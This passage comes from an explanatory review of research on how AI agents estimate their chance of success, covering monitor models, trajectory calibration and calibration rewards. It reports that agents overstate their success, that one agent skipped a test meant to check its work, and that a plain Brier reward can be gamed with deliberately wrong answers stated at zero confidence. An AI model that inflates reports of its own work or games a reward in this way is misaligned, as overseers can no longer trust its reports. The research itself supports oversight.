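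To set the weights, a small language model trained on reading comprehension measures at each step how far the run has moved from the original question and how far the latest observation is from the action that produced it. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of measurements, then estimates whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or badly off course. Training the hidden Markov model requires runs in which people have labelled these states.

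Zhao and colleagues tested the method with two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o, running as question-answering agents that could search the web or Wikipedia. The largest gains were on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. With Llama 3 70B, the method's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.610 for semantic entropy and 0.629 for the same formula with equal weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the method's AUROC with GPT-4o was 0.626, only slightly higher than the 0.612 with equal weights.

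Zhao and colleagues also tried simpler weights that need no labelled runs, and the results weaken the case for the hidden Markov model. They based these weights on the raw distances, on how close a step is to the final answer, or on both. The trained weights beat all of these in seven of nine comparisons, but by 0.003 or less in three of the seven. On StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B, the raw distances did better, at 0.809. Most of the benefit seems to come from measuring whether the agent has strayed, so someone without labelled runs would lose little by using the simpler weights.

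Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, object that SAUP needs labels from the kind of task it will be used on, and derive a method that doesn't. They split the uncertainty about the decision at step t, written yₜ, into two parts:

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The first part is intrinsic uncertainty, which remains once all the earlier decisions are known. The second is inherited uncertainty, which is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones, or how much knowing them reduces the uncertainty about this one.

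Suppose the coding agent has an even chance of opening either of two files in step 2. One file leads it to choose 28 February in step 3 and the other leads it to choose 1 March, each with probability 1. The intrinsic uncertainty at step 3 is then zero, because the file determines the date, and a method that looked only at step 3 would find no uncertainty. Across all possible runs, however, the two dates are equally likely, so the choice of date has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, all of it inherited from step 2.

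Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every possible run. UProp instead samples ten complete runs, and at each step it generates ten candidate actions and carries out one of them. To estimate how much uncertainty a step inherits, it measures how much the candidates at earlier steps differed from the actions taken. If all ten candidates were nearly identical, the next step inherits almost no uncertainty. A final adjustment stops long runs from looking doubtful merely because they are long.

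Duan and colleagues compared UProp with seven single-answer measures averaged over the steps. On operating-system tasks from AgentBench, where agents type commands into a Linux computer, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for ordinary entropy, the best of the seven. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593.

When Duan and colleagues removed inherited uncertainty from their method, the AUROC on the Linux tasks fell by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points, which they take as evidence that it is important. But for four of the five models, the method without it did worse than averaging the entropy of the steps. The full method's gain of about 2 points over that average is a fairer measure of what inherited uncertainty contributes.

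For a ten-step task, the method requires a thousand sampled actions and ten runs through the task, so it can't be used for an agent that sends real emails. It also judges how different two actions are by comparing their text, assuming that similarly worded actions have similar consequences. That is risky with computer commands, where changing one character can change the result completely.

SAUP and UProp produce scores that can rank runs but are not probabilities. As with token probabilities, past results are needed to convert these scores into chances of success.

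### Fitting a model to the whole record

If labelled runs are needed anyway, a program can learn directly from them which patterns precede failure. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) takes this approach with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses the log-probabilities of all the tokens an agent writes during a run.

A program reduces this record to 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it varies within a step. Still others cover the first and last steps, which may show a bad start or an uncertain finish, and simple facts such as the number of steps. A logistic model then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability, much as a simple probe does with activations. Zhang and colleagues keep the model small because labelled runs are expensive.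 In one version, training sets the weights of unhelpful numbers to zero.

They tested it on eight benchmarks with six models. The table shows results for the version with fewer features on three benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (very hard questions written by experts). Temperature scaling, described earlier, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

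| Method | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | HLE ECE | HLE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probability, all steps | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.414 | 0.649 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.077 | 0.691 | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.433 | 0.570 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

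ECE on HLE fell sharply, from 0.433 to 0.031, but this is weak evidence that the method can tell good runs from bad ones. Temperature scaling can't move a probability from above 0.5 to below it, so it can't correct an agent that is confident on tasks it nearly always fails. A logistic model can, because its constant shifts every estimate downwards, and this probably explains much of the drop. Ranking on HLE improved far less, to an AUROC of 0.644 from 0.628 for the best simpler method, which applied temperature scaling to the final step alone. The gains in ranking on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the features carry information about individual runs.

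Training the small model requires relatively few labelled runs. With 100 to 400 runs on SimpleQA, its error was lower and steadier than that of five more flexible alternatives, including neural networks trained on the raw log-probabilities. A second language model labelled the runs and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so some labels are wrong.

Seven of the eight benchmarks consist of questions with a definite answer, and only GAIA was chosen to test planning and tool use on open-ended tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that a version trained on several datasets other than GAIA had the lowest ECE of any method on GAIA.

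### Splitting success into claims

Many companies can't use any of these methods because their agent runs on a commercial model that doesn't expose its token probabilities, they have no labelled runs, and they can't afford to repeat each task ten times. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues designed a method for this situation in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026).

| Method | Token probabilities | Labelled runs | Runs per task |
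|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | Needed | Needed for trained weights | 1 |
| UProp | Needed | Not needed | 10 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Needed | Needed | 1 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graphs | Not needed | Not needed | 1 |

An outside monitor, a second model, reads the finished run and builds an argument about whether the agent succeeded. King and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has tried to fix a function for averaging a list of numbers. The function's original loop stopped one item too early (an off-by-one error), so it gave the average of 1, 2 and 3 as 1.5.

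1. The model splits the claim that the task succeeded into smaller claims, which must all be true for the task to have succeeded and must together be enough. Here they are that the agent fixed the reported bug and that it introduced no new defects. The model then restates general claims in terms of the task. "The bug is fixed" becomes "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once".
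2. It attaches evidence from the run to each claim at the bottom of the resulting tree and marks it as supporting the claim, undermining it or showing that something went unverified. In step 14 the agent ran the repaired function and got the right output, which supports the claim about the loop. In steps 20 to 25 it gave up on running the project's tests because some software wouldn't install, so part of the claim is unverified.
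3. In a separate query for each of these claims, the model states a probability that the claim is true. It sees the evidence and a shortened record of the run.
4. A program multiplies the probabilities. If the claim about the loop got 0.9 and the claim about new defects got 0.8, the estimate for the task would be 0.72.

King and colleagues tested this on 2,094 runs by agents based on GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The agents succeeded on 73.3% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), 39.2% of those from EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work with many tools) and 48.9% of those from SkillsBench (long tasks with written instructions for the agent).

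The main alternatives were to ask the second model directly for its confidence, to ask it ten times whether the agent had succeeded and count the positive answers, and to compute the probability it assigned to the agent's last action. The table gives ECE and AUROC with Qwen-3.8 27B as the second model.

| Method | SWE-bench ECE | SWE-bench AUROC | EnterpriseOps ECE | EnterpriseOps AUROC | SkillsBench ECE | SkillsBench AUROC |
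|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Ten yes-or-no judgements | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Probability of last action | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graphs | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

The graphs had the lowest ECE on all three benchmarks. This advantage held when King and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks, except against the last-action method on SWE-bench and SkillsBench, where it could be due to chance. An estimate costs 4 to 7 cents, while the runs themselves cost 15 cents to just over a dollar on average.

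The graphs were no better than a direct question at ranking runs on SkillsBench, and they were worse on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench runs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they again improved ECE, from 0.19 to 0.11, but AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54, which is close to guessing.

The Brier scores support the same conclusion. The graphs scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three benchmarks, while always stating the average success rate would have scored about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. The graphs achieved this without using the success rate, which is useful for a company with no labelled runs, but a company that already knows its agent's success rate would gain little in overall accuracy from them.

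### Why the graphs can multiply, and what it costs

Step 4 multiplies probabilities, which Lin and colleagues warn against, but it avoids one of the two difficulties because the probabilities are for claims about the finished work. King and colleagues instruct the model to describe what must be true of the final result, whatever route the agent took. A wrong date in the agent's third step doesn't count if the agent corrects it later. If the finished work fails a claim that is truly necessary, the task has failed by definition, so the method needs no separate assumption about fatal errors.

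The other difficulty, independence, remains. The product is exact only if, given the record of the run, learning that one claim is true wouldn't change the probability of another. Having the record helps. In the fair-coin example where both steps succeed on heads, if the record shows that the coin landed heads, a good estimator would give both steps a probability of 1, and the product would be right. If the record doesn't show the coin, each step gets 1/2 and the product is 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. The off-by-one repair has the same problem. The tests that the agent never ran would have been evidence both about the loop and about new defects, so doubt about the two claims has a common source.

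King and colleagues call the product an approximation and derive how far off it could be. If six claims each have a 0.95 probability of being correct, the product is 0.74, but the true probability that all six hold could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95, depending on how the claims are related. So the product can be much too low but only slightly too high. Overlapping claims lower it further. If the model states the same condition twice in different words, with a probability of 0.8 each time, the product counts the doubt twice and gives 0.64 instead of 0.8.

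The graphs also don't always meet the other requirement, that every smaller claim be necessary, and each unnecessary claim lowers the estimate. King and colleagues had three models check a sample of graphs. In those that Qwen built for EnterpriseOps-Gym, on average only 42% to 64% of the smaller claims followed from the claim above them, depending on which model did the checking.

A single misjudged claim can also make the estimate for the whole task far too low. In one successful run, an agent tried to save a support case with a status that the system rejected, then corrected the status. The graph included the error but not the correction. The claim that the agent had followed the rules got 0.10, and the estimate for the whole task fell to 0.08. A person reading the graph could still find that claim and overrule it.

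Even so, multiplication worked better than the other rules that need no training. King and colleagues compared them on the same graphs for 192 separate EnterpriseOps-Gym runs. Averaging the claim scores gave an ECE of 0.51, taking the lowest gave 0.28, and multiplying them gave 0.13. Building a graph and then asking for one overall probability hardly helped, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores.

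A likely explanation is that two errors partly cancel. The model is too confident about individual claims, but multiplying those confidence estimates together lowers the total. How well the errors cancel depends on the model. With Qwen, the average estimate on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 0.39, the same as the agents' success rate. With GPT-5.6 Sol it was 0.15, so a method meant to correct overconfidence produced severe underconfidence. King and colleagues designed the method for people with no labelled runs, who would have no way of knowing whether their estimates were accurate on average or far too low.

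## How well agents predict their own success

The simplest way to predict whether an agent will succeed is to ask for a probability. The estimate's accuracy depends on when the question is asked, which model answers it and what the agent has been able to check.

Kaddour and colleagues asked models to estimate an agent's chance of success before, during and after the work. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks in runs of up to about 15 minutes. A separate instance of the same model made each estimate, so the judge had the same abilities as the agent and only its information changed. It had the task and existing code before the work, the record of the run so far during the work, and the finished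 patch afterwards.

### Before and after the work

The table gives the average estimates, with 95% confidence intervals for AUROC where the paper reports them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| The same, after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
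| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC for the finished patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| The same, after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Every average estimate was far above the true success rate. Gemini's average before starting work was 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task above another. Agents also overrated failed attempts more often than they underrated successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, but only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3.

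Predicting each agent's overall success rate for every task would have given better (lower) Brier scores than the agents' own estimates. For GPT, which succeeded on 35% of tasks, this constant prediction scores 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, while the best of the three GPT methods in the table scored 0.31. The corresponding scores are 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude.

The estimates were not much better at ranking tasks by their chance of success. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the intervals are wide, and only the one for Claude after a search for bugs clearly excludes chance. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than estimates of the finished patch, although the judge had less information then. That consistency is curious, but none of the differences is statistically significant on its own.

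Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the judge from the task's difficulty. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the exact name of an internal setting and had no reference for it. After seeing a tidy patch, which turned out to fail, the judge estimated 82%.

GPT and Gemini also judged each other's patches on 25 tasks, to test whether a preference for their own work explained their optimism. Both were overconfident whoever had written the patch. Only GPT rated its own patches higher, giving them an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%.

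### Asking for bugs

The ordinary instruction was to review the patch and estimate the chance that it was correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the judge to look for problems before making its estimate. In another failed patch, an agent had made a one-line change to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search. Under the ordinary instruction, the judge gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct because the line matched the code around it. When told to look for problems first, the judge read further, noticed that later code would still leave the identifier out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

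On average the new instruction lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points, and ECE fell for all three models. The judges may not have found more bugs, though, because lowering all of an overconfident judge's estimates by the same amount also improves calibration. Comparing the drop for correct patches with the drop for failed ones would distinguish the two explanations.

Asking GPT to hunt for bugs lowered its estimates by 11 points for correct patches and 12 for failed ones, so this did little more than shift all the estimates down. Platt scaling corrected the estimates much better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for correct patches and 18 for failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. For these two models the bug hunt seems to have uncovered real faults, although neither difference between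 correct and failed patches is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The bug hunt cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

Agreement between models was a poor safeguard against wrong predictions. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When instructed to look for bugs, they agreed on fewer tasks (44%), but more of their shared predictions were right (38%).

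### Stronger models and past failures

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", but every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The models made their predictions without extended reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before answering.

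More recent results also give little reason to expect that capability alone will fix the problem. Lin and colleagues gave the same 300 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. Gemini answered more of them correctly (71.7% compared with 65.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 compared with 0.125). King and colleagues studied runs from still newer models, including GPT-5.5. Asking a second model directly for its confidence ranked those runs only moderately better than chance.

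Barkan and colleagues tested whether models predict their own success better after seeing themselves fail. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. It could see how its earlier contracts had turned out, and it was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Half of the tasks were within its ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

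GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions and made roughly no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose because it was more selective. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. Its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and every model in the experiment kept predicting success more than half the time. Predicting success was also easier in this test than in real work, because the test used only tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed, which left out the borderline cases.

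The contracts also provide evidence that models act on their stated confidence. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a confidence cut-off above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Such cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions. The models behaved much like a cautious person who believed the stated probabilities, and they lost money because those probabilities were too high.

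### Confidence during a run

An estimate made partway through a run could be the most useful kind, because a user could stop a doomed run before it wastes more time or does damage. Kaddour and colleagues gave the second instance the record of each run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. The last row of the table repeats the estimates for the finished patch.

| Point in the run | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
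|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Confidence fell over the course of 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, but the drop did little to distinguish failing runs from successful ones. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points throughout, and Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs (by 46 points) than in failed ones (by 38). A rule that stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first measurement to 0.64 at the other two. Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and GPT's stayed close to chance.

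Claude also gave the only underconfident estimate, 17% at the third point against a true success rate of 27%. Once the patch was finished, the average estimate jumped to 61%. The judge may have reacted in both cases to how tidy the work looked, since the record of a run is full of false starts and error messages and a finished patch has none.

Lin and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend, with overconfidence growing as runs went on. At every step, they asked the acting agent itself how likely its final answer was to be correct. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-32B, answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. It could search for articles and had at most six steps.

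| Step | Runs that reached it | Average stated confidence | Success rate of those runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The agent was underconfident at first and badly overconfident by the end. A single calibration score for all the steps obscures this change, because the two errors partly cancel. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step on the same questions. Its overconfidence was +0.245 early in its runs and +0.608 late in them, although the late figure comes from only 13 estimates.

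Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from which runs they count. Kaddour and colleagues sampled every run at fixed fractions of its length, so the true success rate is the same at every point, and falling confidence brings the estimates closer to it. Lin and colleagues compared confidence at each step with the success rate of the runs that got that far. Long runs on this task mostly fail. Of the 201 runs that finished in three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with 13% of the 15 that reached step 6. Stated confidence fell after step 3 in this study too, from 0.842 to 0.453, but the success rate of the remaining runs fell faster.

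The gap between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate can shrink or grow over the same runs, depending on whether it is measured at fixed fractions of each run or at fixed step numbers. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and succeeds in 50, and in each run its confidence starts at 70% and drops to 50% towards the end. Measured at fixed fractions, the gap shrinks from 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 to zero. Suppose also that 40 of the runs are still going at step 20, that the agent states 50% confidence in all of them, and that only 4 succeed. The gap at step 20 is then 0.50 − 0.10 = +0.40, twice what it was at the start.

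The comparison by step is more relevant to someone watching a live run, because they can see that the run has reached step 20 but can't know that it is 75% complete until it ends.

Counting different runs doesn't explain everything, though. Lin and colleagues also ran agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to do a chore. An agent based on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 31.7% of its runs. Its confidence was 0.301 too high over the first ten steps, so it averaged about 0.62 or a little less. Over the last ten steps it was 0.832 too high, so it averaged at least 0.83. The agent's average confidence therefore rose even though most of the remaining runs would fail.

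Barkan and colleagues ran a cleaner test with ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They asked the acting agent for its chance of success after every tool call, and told it that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task. When a run ended, they carried its last estimate forward to all later steps, so every step covered the same tasks and had the same true success rate. All the Claude Sonnet models still became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

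The Sonnet models' confidence was somewhat informative early on. They quickly grew more confident on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they were failing, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models improved gradually instead.

Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence when reading the record of a run, whereas the Sonnet models gained confidence while working. This may be because Opus was a second instance told to look for signs of confusion, while the Sonnet models were judging their own work in progress. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three ways of prompting agents for their confidence all gave estimates above the true success rate, and suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it, which would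 fit this explanation. But the explanation remains a guess, because the models and tasks also differed and neither experiment had an acting agent and a second instance judge the same run.

### What the step number alone can predict

If long runs mostly fail, a monitor could predict success just by counting steps, ignoring what the agent reports. Lin and colleagues built this baseline by fitting a simple curve to past runs to estimate the chance of success at each step number. The table compares this baseline with stated confidence in ALFWorld.

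| Agent | Signal | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Stated confidence | 0.533 | 0.300 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Step number | 0.755 | 0.168 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated confidence | 0.293 | 0.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Step number | 0.768 | 0.089 |

Counting steps was by far the best predictor of success on both measures, because successful runs end early and failing runs use up the budget. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of chore and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time.

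These AUROC figures pool estimates from every step of every run, so most of the pairs they compare come from different steps, such as step 5 of one run and step 45 of another. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that pooled scores mix foresight with the effects of how far a run has got and how hard its task is. The step-number baseline has no foresight about individual runs. It assigns the same probability to any two runs at step 20, so its AUROC for such pairs is exactly 0.5.

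The same pooling probably explains much of Llama's 0.293, which is worse than guessing. The agent's confidence rose with the step number while the success rate of the remaining runs fell, so pairs from different steps tended to be ranked in the wrong order. The agent might still have had some ability to tell good runs from bad ones at any given step. But a fixed rule such as "stop when confidence drops below 50%" would have tended to stop the wrong runs, because it treats 40% at step 5 the same as 40% at step 45.

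The step number doesn't always predict success better than stated confidence. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-32B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.591 and the step number 0.562, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the runs were so short and similar in length that the step number was no better than guessing. Stated confidence ranked those runs better, although its probabilities were much less accurate. Stated confidence is worth collecting only if it improves on the step number, and that has to be measured for each kind of task.

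Adjusting the stated probabilities using past runs greatly improves average calibration but works less well at individual steps within a run. Lin and colleagues fitted one rising curve to all the HotpotQA estimates from Qwen2.5-32B. The pooled calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gap at step 6 was +0.414 after the correction, slightly worse than before. A single curve adjusts an 80% estimate the same way at step 2 and step 6, although the two correspond to very different chances of success. Fitting a separate curve for each step would need many more long runs.

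In ALFWorld, the agents also stated their confidence in each action. This confidence was too low on average, even late in a run, when their forecasts for the whole task were far too high. An agent's calibration on one kind of estimate therefore doesn't predict its calibration on the other.

Although the agents' average confidence in their actions was low, they didn't necessarily notice their mistakes. ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate how many steps remain to the goal, so Lin and colleagues could find the first action in each run that increased this number. Qwen took this action about a third of the way through, with an average confidence of 0.86. Its average over the first ten steps was at most about 0.78, so if anything it was more confident than usual when it first went wrong. In 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10%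 of them succeeded. Too little of the budget was left, so a warning that comes only once failure is obvious is too late to save most of these runs.

A model's activations may predict its success better than its stated confidence does. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained probes on the activations of three open coding models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. The best probe for each combination of model and task had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, while token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were trained on labelled runs of the same kind of task they were tested on, so they may partly have learned to recognise hard tasks. Mammen and colleagues did not test stated confidence, so their results don't show how the probes compare with the agent's own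 report.

### How tools change confidence

An agent's confidence also depends on what its tools return. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared search, which returns text that may be irrelevant, with a code interpreter, which runs a calculation and returns a definite result or an error. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with no tool, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning in how to use it. To see how tools affected unjustified confidence, they averaged the model's confidence in its wrong answers, using only the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

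| Tool | Questions | No tool | Tool with instructions | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search | HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code interpreter | AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code interpreter | AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code interpreter | MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The first two sets contain factual questions and the other three contain mathematics problems. Search made the model surer of its wrong answers, and the interpreter made it less sure of them. Training strengthened both effects, and the differences between the model without a tool and the model trained to use one were statistically significant.

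Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback the agent gets. A search nearly always returns something that looks like evidence, even when it doesn't answer the question, while an interpreter's output can show that the agent is wrong. In the bug fix, reading an article about leap years might have made the agent more confident that 28 February was right, but the failing test showed that the date was wrong.

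The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The experiment used search only for factual questions and the interpreter only for mathematics, so the subject may have affected confidence as well as the tool. Confidence on the mathematics problems also started at about 0.97, which left little room for it to rise. When the model had only instructions for using the interpreter and no training, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.4% to 48.6%, so some of the lost confidence may have come from difficulty using the tool. The trained version is better evidence, because its accuracy rose to 77.0% while its confidence in wrong answers fell.

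Even then, the model gave its wrong answers a confidence of almost 0.9. The Claude Sonnet agents that Barkan and colleagues tested could also run code throughout their work, but they still grew more overconfident. The ability to run checks helps only if the agent chooses a check that its work could fail and takes the result seriously. The agent in the bug fix had such a check but marked it to be skipped.

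## Training agents to state better confidence and to act on it

Developers can train an agent to state more accurate probabilities by adding a reward for accuracy, but they still need a rule for what the agent should do when it states a low probability.

### A reward for honest confidence

Subtracting the Brier score from 1 turns it into a reward, 1 − (c − Y)², for a run with stated probability c and outcome Y. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

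p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's average reward is highest when its stated confidence c equals its chance of success p. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 0.3, but only 0.43 by stating 0.9.

Used alone, this reward has a loophole. A model can earn the full reward of 1 on every question by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by also rewarding the model for being right. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

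Y − (c − Y)²

If the model honestly states its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. With honest confidence, a deliberately wrong answer now earns 0, and an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. If the logarithmic rule replaced the squared error, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. That is less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

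### Results on single answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence estimate. The table also shows results on six datasets outside the training data.

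| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model judging the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

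The model trained with the correctness reward has an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.5, which is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. RLCR corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy.

On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.10. But a second model trained to judge the answers did equally well on ECE and was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

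Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error was still only 0.09 and its output was less than half as long. Its error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

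### Scoring every step against the final outcome

An agent needs a different training target because a sensible action can belong to a run that fails. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara has an agent state, with every action, how likely the whole run is to succeed. When the run ends, a program scores all these estimates against its outcome, by default with the squared-error reward, so nobody has to label individual steps. When training a live agent, Hathidara has it attempt each task six times and reinforces the steps that did better than the group's average in task success and in the quality of their confidence estimates.

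Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table shows how reliably the model's confidence was higher for steps from successful runs than for steps from failed ones.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC of step number and output length alone | AUROC after training, with those two factored out |
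|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, a predictor that used only the step number and output length still did better than the trained confidence. But the trained confidence did carry some information beyond those two measures. Before training, controlling for them had left the confidence close to chance in all three environments. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successes.

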